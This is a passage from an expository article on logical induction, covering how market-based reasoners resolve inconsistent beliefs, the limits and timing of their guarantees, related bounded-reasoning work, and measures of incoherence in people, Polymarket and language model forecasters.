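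MarketMaker receives all the orders before it sets any prices, so the published beliefs of the algorithm's reasoner already include the correction, though early on it may be incomplete. The conflict is between different traders' opinions, and the reasoner does not first publish 50 and 30 and then correct them.

In this market, being sure of a probability means that it takes a large order to move the price, which is different from being sure whether the statement is true. Savage pointed out that someone can be sure that a penny has a 1/2 probability of landing heads on the first toss and also be convinced that it's a trick penny that always lands the same way. Similarly, many traders may be ready to trade against any move away from a price of 10 cents for "this remote digit is a 7", even though they all know the share will end up worth either a dollar or nothing. This weight behind a price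 is not a probability of a probability, so it doesn't lead to an endless hierarchy of probabilities.

In the full algorithm, weight depends on how sharply traders respond to prices, how much of their budgets they have left, and how early they appear on the list of programs. Budgets reflect past success, but the order of the list is arbitrary. With weights of 1 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, the prices would have settled at 65 and 35 cents. Two logical inductors can therefore correct the same inconsistency differently and both satisfy the criterion.

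### The nearest coherent probabilities

Another approach uses no traders and replaces the current probabilities with the closest coherent ones. If distance is the sum of the squared changes, the closest coherent pair to 50 and 30 is 60 and 40, which raises each price by 10 cents.

This correction is guaranteed to bring the prices closer to the truth values, while the market's correction may not. One can score a pair of prices by adding up the squared differences between the prices and the truth values, so a lower score is better. If φ is true, the original prices score 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, and the nearest coherent pair scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If φ is false, the scores are 0.74 and 0.72, so the correction improves the score by 0.02 either way. The market's prices of 55 and 45 cents score 0.405 if φ is true, which is worse than the original 0.34.

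But this score treats an error about φ as exactly as bad as an error about "not φ". If errors about φ count three times as much, the original prices score 0.84 or 1.24, depending on whether φ is true, and the market's prices score 0.81 or 1.21. The market's repair is then the one with the guaranteed improvement. In fact, 55 and 45 are the nearest coherent prices when distance is measured by

$$3(a - 0.5)^2 + (b - 0.3)^2.$$

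So the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each opinion. The result of equal weighting depends on how the reasoner happens to list its beliefs, so it isn't neutral. If the reasoner also writes down "not not φ" at 50 cents, the nearest coherent prices for φ and "not φ" change from 60 and 40 to about 57 and 43, even though the reasoner has learned nothing. In the market, adding "not not φ" with no opinions about it gives it the price of φ and changes nothing else.

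Most statements have more than one relation to others, so repairing one inconsistency can cause another. Suppose φ is also equivalent to a statement ψ, which traders with a weight of 4 price at 50 cents. If the reasoner first repairs φ against its negation, φ rises to 55 cents and no longer agrees with ψ. A market that processes all orders at once, with very strong arbitrage, settles at 52.5 cents for φ and ψ and 47.5 for "not φ". Garrabrant and colleagues describe a larger case with seven statements, of which exactly three are true, so the seven prices should add up to 3 dollars. If the deductive process refutes one statement, the prices of the other six must rise to keep the total at 3, while evidence about individual statements pushes their prices up or down. They describe each day's beliefs as the product of many such constraints.

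### Five cases from Demski

Demski lists five situations in which people who notice an inconsistency tend to correct it in a particular direction. These cases can be used to test whether the market mechanism can do more than compromise between the conflicting beliefs.

One such inconsistency arises when someone values an event at 4.2 units, then divides it into two exclusive possibilities and values these at 1.1 and 3.4. The value of the whole should be an average of the two, weighted by how probable each possibility is, so it cannot exceed 3.4. People usually trust the parts and recalculate the whole. Savage quotes de Finetti making a similar point, that the laws of probability are useful because they reduce a judgment we can hardly make directly to others we can make more easily.

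Garrabrant and colleagues extend their theory from probabilities to expected values, so a logical inductor can represent this kind of conflict if the values are well-defined quantities. The same problem is easier to follow with probabilities. Suppose the whole costs 42 cents and the parts cost 11 and 34, a total of 45. If all three prices have equal weight, an arbitrageur would move them to 43, 10 and 33. This makes the prices coherent, but it changes each part as much as the whole.

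To favour the parts, the market needs a trader that bets the mistake is in the price of the whole. It could deal only in shares of the whole, buying when the prices of the parts add up to more and selling when they add up to less. Unlike the arbitrageur, it can lose money, because the event may turn out false after it has bought. It makes steady gains only if the parts have been more accurate over many events, and in that case the prices must eventually follow them. If unpacking an event mostly makes people overestimate it, the trader loses. So a logical inductor can learn Demski's rule where the rule works, without having it built in.

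Base-rate neglect is similar. Suppose every prime number passes a quick test, but so do 1% of other numbers. Among 230 numbers of a hundred digits, we expect one prime and about 2.3 others to pass, so a number that passes has about a 30% chance of being prime. A reasoner who ignores how rare primes are might say 99%. If it kept doing this, a trader who didn't know Bayes' theorem could still sell it a share each time and gain about 69 cents on average.

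Demski observes that people who discover this mistake usually keep the base rate and change the other belief. The market does the same here, since many settled cases support the claim that primes are rare, while bets at the 99% price keep losing money. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result for statements that arithmetic eventually settles. If an efficient program can pick out an infinite series of these statements, even by looking at the prices, and the average difference between price and truth approaches a limit, that limit is zero.

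In another of Demski's cases, someone notices that two claims they had held different beliefs about are equivalent. If the beliefs about one are sharp and those about the other are vague, the corrected beliefs tend to end up closer to the sharp ones. For example, a reasoner might have two descriptions of what turns out to be the same digit. Under one, it gives 91% to a 7 and 1% to each other value, and under the other, it gives 10% to every value. If both sets of prices had equal weight, an arbitrageur would bring the price of a 7 to 50.5 cents. If the sharp prices had nine times as much weight, the price would be 82.9 cents.

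The sharp belief prevails only if it also has more weight. This seems right, because a probability of 10% for each digit can express either complete ignorance or the considered view of traders who have watched thousands of digits. But averaging works poorly when the two beliefs rest on independent evidence. If two independent clues would each raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 70%, together they raise it to about 84%, but any average of the two beliefs is still 70%. Another trader would have to learn that such claims turn out to be true more often than either price implies.

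The remaining two cases are about choices. Someone who discovers that a habit doesn't serve their goals usually changes the habit, not their view of their goals. Someone who finds that they are acting against their beliefs usually corrects the action. Demski notes exceptions to both. Logical induction doesn't help with either case, because it only outputs prices. It could correctly give 99% to "I will pay 20 cents for a ticket on this digit tomorrow" and 10% to the ticket paying a dollar. The purchase would be a bad one, but the two prices are consistent, so no trader can profit from them and nothing in the market would prevent the purchase. The theory can also assign a probability to a claim about the reasoner's goals, but it doesn't determine whether the goal or the behaviour should change.

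### What a logical inductor is certain to notice

A trader can correct only the inconsistencies it finds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to respect relations between statements if a fast program can list the statements. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each input n, exactly one of the statements "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. A fast program can list these statements because writing them down doesn't require running the slow program. The theorem implies that on day n, the prices of the three statements about input n add up to a dollar, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

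The proof uses a trader that acts when the total is wrong by more than a fixed amount, say 5 cents. If the three prices add up to more than $1.05, it sells one share of each, and if they add up to less than $0.95, it buys one of each. It then waits until the total value of its shares is the same in every plausible world, takes a profit of at least 5 cents, and starts again. If the total were wrong by more than 5 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat this forever at limited risk and would exploit the reasoner. So the total is wrong by that much on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any positive amount.

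Arithmetic only has to prove, for each individual input, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2. It doesn't have to prove the general rule that the program always does so. The same holds for other relations that can be written as a sum or an inequality. For example, if a helper program returns an error only on inputs where the main program outputs 0, the price of "the output is 0" will eventually stay at least as high as the price of "the helper returns an error". The guarantee covers only the relations between prices, so the three prices can add up to a dollar even when the wrong output has the highest price.

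The reasoner therefore eventually corrects a repeated pattern, although the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. It also eventually resolves a conflict between two particular statements if it keeps trading them, because otherwise a trader could make the same profit every day. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a particular conflict will be resolved by a particular day. The theorem allows mistakes on any finite number of early inputs, so a reasoner may still be certain of two different outputs for input 7. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could replace its first million days of beliefs with contradictions and it would still meet the criterion.

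The algorithm in "Logical Induction" can leave prices inconsistent for a time because MarketMaker allows the combined traders to gain up to $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n. Suppose trader 3 on the list is an arbitrageur that buys one share each of φ and "not φ" at 50 and 30 cents, and no other trader trades them. Its total weight across all budgets is 1/8, so its gain of 20 cents counts as 2.5 cents. The limit on day 5 is about 3.1 cents, so MarketMaker may leave the gap open. On day 6 the limit falls to about 1.6 cents, and MarketMaker has to narrow the gap. If the arbitrageur were trader 1,000, the gap could remain through day 1,002.

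The theorem also doesn't cover patterns that no fast program can list. For instance, two very different programs may always give the same output, but finding such pairs may take a long search, and a trader can't bet on a match it hasn't found. The prices for any particular pair still agree in the limit, but there is no guarantee that the prices for the nth pair will agree by about day n.

### Why a reasoner cannot check everything

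A reasoner could more simply check all its beliefs against each other every day. Checking them in pairs is fast but misses some inconsistencies. Suppose a reasoner gives 40% to each of three claims about a digit: that it is below 4, that it is from 4 to 6, and that it is above 6. Any two add up to 80%, which is fine for claims that exclude each other. All three add up to 120%, so the mistake can be found only by checking them together.

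A complete check has to consider combinations of truth values. Twelve statements have 4,096, and Cherniak's 140 beliefs have far too many for any computer to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we don't know how many beliefs a person can check at once. If experiments showed that people cannot check even twelve, it adds, rationality might not require them to keep even twelve beliefs consistent. It also describes a more lenient view, that people should do what they can, and that a reflective adult who checks many beliefs is more rational than a child who checks few.

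With probabilities, the reasoner must find out whether one can distribute a total probability of 1 over the rows of the truth table so that every statement gets its assigned probability. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. If a suitable distribution exists, one exists that uses at most one more row than there are statements, so 141 rows are enough for 140 statements. Someone who is given the right rows can verify the answer quickly, but finding them is hard. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is still NP-complete when every statement has probability 1, because the reasoner must then find out whether all the statements can be true together.

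Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program, even with unlimited time, can decide in every case whether statements that use "for all" and "there exists" contradict each other. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end, and the reasoner can't tell whether its beliefs are consistent or it just hasn't searched long enough.

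Logical induction requires only that no trader can keep profiting from the faults it finds, so the reasoner never needs a complete check for consistency. A computable reasoner can meet this standard, although MarketMaker's search through truth tables would be impractically slow for as few as 140 statements.

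## How long the guarantees take to arrive

Many theorems guarantee that a logical inductor prices a series of statements correctly in a timely manner, meaning that the error in the price of the nth statement on day n vanishes as n grows. Such a reasoner can price statements correctly long before their proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program can write out a series of theorems, but the shortest proof of the nth one has $2^n$ characters. If the deductive process releases proofs of up to n characters by day n, the proof of the 100th theorem arrives on day $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A reasoner that has learned the pattern is confident of that theorem on day 100.

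But nothing guarantees that the reasoner will have learned the pattern by day 100, because the theorems hold only in the limit. They guarantee that the error eventually stays below any given margin, such as 5 cents. That could happen by day 10 or not until day $10^{100}$, and either way the reasoner counts as having priced the series in a timely manner.

### Why no program can compute a deadline

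Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, whatever logical inductor we choose, no program can compute, for every theorem, a day by which the reasoner will be confident of it.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, the price of φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). A program could then find out whether any given statement φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ. The other looks for a day n and a whole number b with

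$$n > f(\varphi, 1/b) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) \leq 1 - 1/b,$$

that is, for a day on which φ is cheaper than any theorem could still be.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the other search never does. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's price for any statement approaches a limit. If φ is not a theorem, that limit is below a dollar. If the limit is 97 cents, for example, the price eventually stays below 98 cents, so the search through the days succeeds with b = 50. One of the two searches therefore always ends, and the program determines whether φ is a theorem. Church and Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so f is not computable.

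The argument relies on the fact that the price of an unprovable statement φ can't approach a dollar. If it did, a trader could sell one share at 50 cents or more, another at 75 or more, another at 87.5 or more, and so on. It could lose at most 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, or one dollar in total. Since φ can't be proved, there is always a plausible world in which φ is false and the trader keeps everything it received, so its gains would have no upper limit.

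The proof of this weakness applies to any computable method that becomes certain of every theorem and of nothing unprovable, not only to logical induction. Someone who waits for proofs is no better off, because no program can work out from a statement how long its shortest proof might be.

The same reasoning shows that no program can compute the limits that the prices approach. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) find a similar obstacle for inductive logics, which are systems that assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. If the language includes arithmetic, several natural proposals lead to probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define. The most natural way to weaken the proposals makes the probabilities definable but still not computable, which is also true of the limits of a logical inductor's prices. A program can compute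 the prices for each day, but not how far they are from their limits.

### How many mistakes the algorithm can make

Although no program can compute a deadline, the construction limits how much each trader can win. By the earlier argument about TradingFirm, trader k with a budget of b dollars can never be more than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars ahead. For trader 100 with a budget of 1 dollar, that is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. If this trader gains 10 cents from each of the reasoner's errors, the limit allows about $7.6 \times 10^{31}$ errors. At one error a day, that many errors would take about $2 \times 10^{29}$ years.

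This number is so large mostly because the weights halve with each step down the list. Garrabrant and colleagues say they optimised their definitions for clarity rather than efficiency, and other weights would work. For example, $2^{-k}$ could be replaced with $1/(k(k+1))$. These weights also add up to 1, so the argument still holds, but the limit for trader 100 falls to 3 × 10,100 × 2 = 60,600 dollars. That allows 606,000 errors of 10 cents.

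A trader can also reinvest its winnings. Suppose trader 100 can pay 90 cents for shares that always turn out to be worth a dollar, and each purchase pays out before it makes the next one. If it stakes almost all its money every time, its wealth grows by about 11% per error. It would reach the original limit after about 680 errors, and the limit under the slower weights after little more than 100. So the figure of $7.6 \times 10^{31}$ is only the upper bound from the simplest argument. A trader that exploits the same fault more cleverly may force the reasoner to correct it much sooner.

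However, these limits apply only to the errors from which the trader profits, and late proofs can leave long gaps between those errors. In the series of theorems above, the proof of the nth statement arrives on day $2^n$. Suppose a trader buys a share whenever the price is below 95 cents, but never holds more than one unproved share at a time, to limit its risk. It buys on day 1, waits for the proof on day 2, and buys again. Its next purchases are on days 4, 16 and 65,536. The sixth comes on day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. Until then, the reasoner can misprice every statement in the series without losing another cent to this trader. A trader with more money could hold more shares, but it would soon run into the same delay.

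The trader still makes infinitely many purchases, so its gains have no upper limit and the theorem holds. But even a limit of 100 profitable errors gives no useful date if the proofs come this late.

The limit on a trader's gains also depends on its position on the list, and the order of the list is arbitrary. If the list orders programs by length, a 20-bit program may come after about a million others. With the original weights, its gains could reach roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ dollars. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce this to a few trillion, but no choice of weights keeps the limit low for every trader. Infinitely many weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero, so the limits must grow down the list.

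### Any finite number of days can be nonsense

These limits are specific to one algorithm. The criterion itself allows a logical inductor's prices to be arbitrarily bad on any finite number of days, as in the earlier example of a million days of contradictory beliefs.

To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues compare two reasoners whose prices differ on only finitely many days. Say the second reasoner's prices are nonsense for the first million days and match the first reasoner's after that. Suppose some trader exploits the first reasoner. It might not exploit the second, because the trader's orders may depend on old prices. For example, the number of shares it buys each day may equal the price of φ on day 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore make a copy of the trader that uses a stored table of the first reasoner's old prices in place of the second's. The table never grows, so the copy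 is still fast enough.

From day 1,000,001 on, the copy makes the same trades at the same prices against the second reasoner as the original makes against the first. Their total gains can differ only by a fixed amount from the first million days. So if the original's gains have no upper limit, neither do the copy's, and the copy exploits the second reasoner. The argument also works in the other direction, so either both reasoners are logical inductors or neither is.

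As a result, the criterion rules out no belief on any given day. A person who lives to 82 has about 30,000 days of beliefs, and whatever those beliefs are, some logical inductor has exactly the same ones for its first 30,000 days. Nobody can tell from a finite record whether a reasoner meets the criterion, even if the record contains nothing but contradictions. Eells complained that a person who never checked their beliefs would meet Hacking's standard. Over any finite lifetime, the logical induction criterion is more lenient, since even someone who noticed the contradictions in their beliefs and kept them could meet it.

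Any guarantee about a reasoner's early beliefs has to come from its algorithm. The algorithm in "Logical Induction" keeps each trader's gains below $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ from the first day. If we replace its first million days of beliefs with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor, but that limit no longer applies.

### The comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use. They compare it to the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. No program can compute it, but its basic method is now common in statistics and machine learning, where many systems combine several predictors, reward accuracy and penalise complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues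 hope logical induction will lead to useful methods in the same way.

The comparison makes the algorithm's running time easier to excuse, but it also shows what logical induction lacks. Suppose Solomonoff's predictor gives a hypothesis an initial weight of w. Its probability for any series of observations is then at least w times the hypothesis's probability for them. If we measure errors by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, this means

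$$\text{loss of the predictor} \leq \text{loss of the hypothesis} + \log_2(1/w)$$

after any number of observations. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down has a weight of about $2^{-100}$, so the predictor's extra loss is never more than about 100 bits. If the hypothesis is certain of each observation and always right, the predictor can give the correct next observation a probability of one half or less at most about 100 times.

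A theorem in Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 paper gives logical inductors a similar advantage. For sequences of new yes-or-no statements that the axioms don't mention, a logical inductor's limiting prices predict at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor. But no program can compute the limiting prices, and the theorem gives no bound on the errors in the prices that a logical inductor does compute on any particular day. Solomonoff's predictor can't run on a computer either, but it would have a bound on its errors from the first observation.

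The arbitrary order of the traders is easier to defend when compared with Solomonoff's predictor, which also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language for measuring simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that for any two predictors of his kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### One algorithm for every source of proofs

The criterion applies to one sequence of prices and one deductive process, so a designer who knows what that process will release could build some of the answers into the prices. A stricter, universal version would require a single algorithm to satisfy the criterion for any deductive process it is given. The algorithm would then have to learn from what it receives, because advance knowledge of one source of proofs would not be enough. The algorithm in "Logical Induction" already satisfies this universal version.

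The original criterion oddly excludes every reasoner whose prices never change, as *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves. It excludes even a reasoner that starts with the final prices of a logical inductor, which are coherent and equal a dollar for every theorem.

The proof uses a branching tree of statements that the deductive process never settles, like the possible answers to an endless list of yes-or-no questions without provable answers. Roughly, a trader first buys a share in the cheaper answer to question 1, which costs at most 50 cents. It then buys a share in "that answer, together with the cheaper answer to question 2", which costs at most 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than a dollar in total. But no proof ever rules out the world in which it chose the right answer every time, and in that world every share pays a dollar, so its possible gains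 are unlimited. An ordinary logical inductor avoids this because such purchases push its prices up.

One could weaken the criterion to accept fixed prices like these, but this seems to matter little if an algorithm must meet the criterion for every deductive process. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on an unpublished proof that any algorithm that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, although the result may need further technical assumptions.

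None of these changes limits how long the guarantees can take to arrive. An algorithm could satisfy the universal version and still output nonsense for its first million days on every deductive process.

### Other classes of traders

Another response is to change which traders the reasoner must withstand, since the polynomial-time limit isn't essential. With a fixed list of 1,000 traders, for example, each could have a weight of 1/1,000, and none with a 1-dollar budget could gain more than 6,000 dollars. But the reasoner would then have no guarantee of learning patterns that these traders don't exploit.

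A larger class has the opposite effect, as an example in *The set of logical inductors is not convex* illustrates. Take an ordinary logical inductor, A, and for each day n the statement "A prices this statement below 50 cents on day n." As with the statement χ earlier, A's prices for these statements settle very close to 50 cents. A second reasoner, B, must withstand every trader that has enough time to calculate A's prices. Such traders can work out whether each statement is true, so B learns to price the true ones near a dollar and the false ones near 0. B also meets the original criterion, because its larger class includes all the efficiently computable traders.

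So two reasoners can meet the same standard even though one is always unsure of statements that the other gets right on the same day. But the average of their prices fails the standard, because it is near 75 cents for true statements and near 25 for false ones. A fast trader can tell them apart from the price alone and gain about 25 cents on each trade.

The choice of class is also closely tied to how we number the days. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* considers the prices of an ordinary logical inductor on days $2^{2^n}$, that is, days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. If we renumber these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and do the same with the releases of the deductive process, even traders that may use exponential time cannot exploit the resulting prices. This is because time polynomial in the old day number is more than exponential in the new one.

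A day is only a unit of counting, with no fixed length. One could make a logical inductor appear to learn a thousand times faster by publishing only every thousandth day's prices, but each new day would then contain the work of a thousand old ones. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between the time needed to compute a day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but they leave measuring it as an open problem.

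### Running time

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give also has no definite running time, though they call the running time "abysmal". It depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries the fractions, and they don't specify either order.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the traders deal in only 20 statements and MarketMaker considers only prices in whole cents. There are $101^{20}$ possible lists of prices, or about $1.2 \times 10^{40}$, and each list has to be checked against $2^{20}$ combinations of truth values. Going through them all would take about $1.3 \times 10^{46}$ checks, or about $4 \times 10^{20}$ years on a computer that made $10^{18}$ checks a second. MarketMaker can stop as soon as it finds suitable prices, but whole cents may soon be too coarse, since by day 10 it must limit the firm's gain to about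 a tenth of a cent.

A better search method could shorten this calculation, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor because the criterion applies only to the prices. But a faster search wouldn't change how many errors the reasoner makes before it learns a pattern.

### Bounds that apply from the first round

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has worked on alternatives to logical induction that make limited computing time or finite error bounds part of the guarantee. *New paper* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced one of them, optimal polynomial-time estimators, a few months after logical induction. These estimators extend the idea of approximation to yes-or-no questions. When a limited reasoner can't solve a problem exactly, Kosoy treats the answer as uncertain and looks for the best estimate that a fast program can produce. An estimator is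 optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

For example, if no fast program can predict remote digits of pi, the best estimate for "this digit is a 7" is 10%, with an average squared error of 0.09. Each estimate takes polynomial time to compute, unlike the prices of a logical inductor. But optimality still holds only in the limit, here as the questions grow longer, and only on average over many questions. *Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* uses a related notion to build a time-limited form of Solomonoff's predictor.

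A different approach is to prove regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses by having to learn, after any given number of rounds. This loss, called regret, is measured against the reward the agent could have guaranteed itself had it known a true description of its environment from the start. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove such bounds for agents whose models may be incomplete. For instance, a robot's model may give exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of probabilities for what people do. Such a model is incomplete, like a trader that knows only one pattern. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, had already argued that the principles of logical induction apply well beyond logical sentences.

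The agent forms its beliefs through a prediction market. Each of the N models has a bettor, and these bettors split about half of the starting wealth equally. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth of all bettors stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true model profits on average whenever the odds are wrong, and its wealth compounds from round to round, like that of the trader that reinvested its winnings. But it starts with about 1/(2N) of the total wealth and can't own more than all of it, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most about 2N.

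Appel and Kosoy measure the error in each round by the squared Hellinger distance. For an event with a true probability of p and a market probability of q, this is

$$1 - \sqrt{pq} - \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)},$$

which is 0 if the two agree and at most 1. They prove that, except with probability δ, the expected errors of all rounds add up to at most

$$\ln(2N/\delta).$$

With 1,000 models and δ = 1%, the market's total error is at most 12.2, however many rounds there are. Each round in which the market gives 50% to an event that has a 10% chance adds about 0.106 to that total, so this can happen in at most 115 rounds. With a million models, the limit on the total rises only to 19.1.

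A separate bettor always bets that the agent expects too much reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 dollar, this bettor keeps the agent from overestimating them by more than 4.7 cents a round on average over 10,000 rounds, again with 99% probability. Over a million rounds, the maximum is about half a cent. Neither calculation depends on long-run behavior that the agent may take an unknown time to reach.

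These bounds are possible because the problem is easier than a logical inductor's. The list of models is finite and at least one of them must be true, whereas a logical inductor faces infinitely many traders, none of which has to describe the world. Appel and Kosoy extend the result to some infinite classes of models, but the total error may then grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their bounds limit the number of mistakes, but they don't address how long it takes to calculate the odds.

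Their market has no deductive process either, and its results come from observations rather than proofs. In the paper's announcement, *New paper: Infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, Kosoy says the agent forms its beliefs in a way similar to logical induction, but thinks a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty also requires metacognition, or reasoning about one's own thinking.

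## Inconsistency in people, markets and language models

The theorems guarantee that a logical inductor eventually corrects certain inconsistencies. They don't establish how inconsistent actual reasoners are, or whether correcting those inconsistencies makes their beliefs more accurate. Researchers have studied both questions in people, betting markets and language models. Comparing reasoners requires a measure of inconsistency, because a Dutch book shows only that some conflict exists, not how large the conflict is.

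### Measuring incoherence by the guaranteed loss

The size of the guaranteed loss is a poor measure of incoherence by itself, because a bookmaker can double the loss by doubling the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divide the loss by the amount of money at risk.

Suppose again that a reasoner prices φ at 50 cents and "not φ" at 30. A trader who buys one share of each pays 80 cents for a sure gain of 20, so the rate of guaranteed gain is 20/80, or 25%. The reasoner could lose 50 cents on the first share and 70 on the second, so from its side the rate is 20/120, or about 17%. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) adds a neutral viewpoint. For example, dividing the 20-cent gain by the shares' combined face value of $2 gives 10%.

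This last rate is also a distance, because the nearest coherent prices, 60 and 40 cents, are each 10 cents away. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits De Bona and Finger with showing in 2015 that measures based on guaranteed losses agree with measures based on distance. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can compute these measures.

A rate of this kind reflects only the worst conflict. A reasoner that prices a hundred unrelated pairs at 50 and 30 cents scores 10%, the same as a reasoner with one such pair. The philosopher Julia Staffel has looked for a measure of overall incoherence. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses a measure from information theory to add up the differences between the estimates and the best-fitting coherent probabilities.

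### People

People tend to give an event a lower probability than the total they give its parts. For example, they give death from natural causes a lower probability than the total they give heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Listing the causes separately reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

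Support theory also predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%. A researcher who checked only such pairs would miss the inconsistency that appears when people consider an event's parts separately.

Anyone who combines forecasts from many people has to deal with incoherent ones. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, and real experts often do neither. One remedy is to replace the forecasts with the nearest coherent probabilities. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* develops another, which gives more weight to people whose forecasts were more coherent.

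In an invented example, Anna gives 70% to rain and 30% to no rain, while Ben gives 60% to rain and 80% to no rain. The nearest coherent pair to Ben's is 40% and 60%. Averaging Anna's 70% with Ben's adjusted 40% gives a 55% probability of rain if both people count equally. If Anna gets three times as much weight because her probabilities were coherent, the result is 62.5%.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested such a combination on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people. The weights depended on two measures of each person's likely credibility. Coherent adjustment produced significantly more accurate combined forecasts with these weights than without them.

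Coherence is convenient for weighting people's judgments because researchers can measure it without waiting for outcomes or keeping records of past forecasts. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, distinguish two ways it can help. In some tasks, such as combining evidence by Bayes' theorem, people can be accurate only if they follow the laws of probability. In others, coherence is a sign that someone knows the subject. Their findings support both explanations, but weighting by coherence sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when the weights were very uneven.

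### A prediction market

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, much as traders do in logical induction. On Polymarket, one of the largest, each yes-or-no question has a "yes" share and a "no" share, whose prices should add up to a dollar. Some questions form a group in which exactly one answer will be yes, such as whether each team in a tournament will win it. The prices of the "yes" shares in the group should also add up to a dollar.

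Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined 17,218 questions that Polymarket settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They looked for chances, while the outcome was still open, to make a riskless profit of at least 5 cents on the dollar, provided all the orders went through. They found at least one such chance in 7,051 questions and in 662 of the 1,578 groups.

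Some of these opportunities may not have been real. If nobody traded a share, Saguillo and colleagues used its last price for up to two and a half hours and then counted the price as zero. This can make a pair of shares look too cheap, and in every conflict they found between "yes" and "no" shares, the prices added up to less than a dollar.

The profits that traders actually made are stronger evidence. They came to about $39.6 million:

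| Prices in conflict | Approximate profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" shares of one question | $10.6 million |
| Questions within one group | $29.0 million |
| Separate but logically related markets | $0.1 million |

The ten most successful accounts made about $8.2 million of this. One user bought both the "yes" and "no" shares of a question for less than 2 cents each and gained about $59,000.

The profit from separate markets may be small partly because related markets are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic that ended on the same day. For the US election of November 2024, this left 46,360 pairs. A language model classified 1,576 of them as dependent, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check left 13. Their definition of dependence also excluded weaker relations, such as the one between winning a semifinal and winning the final.

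One of the 13 pairs covered who would win the popular vote and whether that winner would become president. Its prices offered 6,630 opportunities for a riskless profit. This count doesn't show how long each conflict lasted, but it does show that traders didn't eliminate the conflicts permanently. They had little reason to hurry, because opportunities between separate markets arose mostly when few people were trading, and the maximum profit from one averaged about $100.

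On Polymarket, a trader also has to place several orders to exploit a conflict between prices, and the prices may change after only some of the orders have gone through. Traders in the logical induction algorithm don't face this risk, because all their orders for the day go through at the same prices. A real market can therefore leave a conflict in place when correcting it isn't worth the trouble.

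### Language models

Language models usually answer each question in a separate conversation, without access to their answers to related questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote ten checks for such answers in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, two wordings of the same question should get the same answer, and the probability of "P and Q" should equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P.

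They measure violations by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker who raises the price as the trader buys. If a model gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the profit in dollars is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

For 50% and 60%, this is about 1 cent, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, it is nearly 6 cents, although the total is again off by ten percentage points. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

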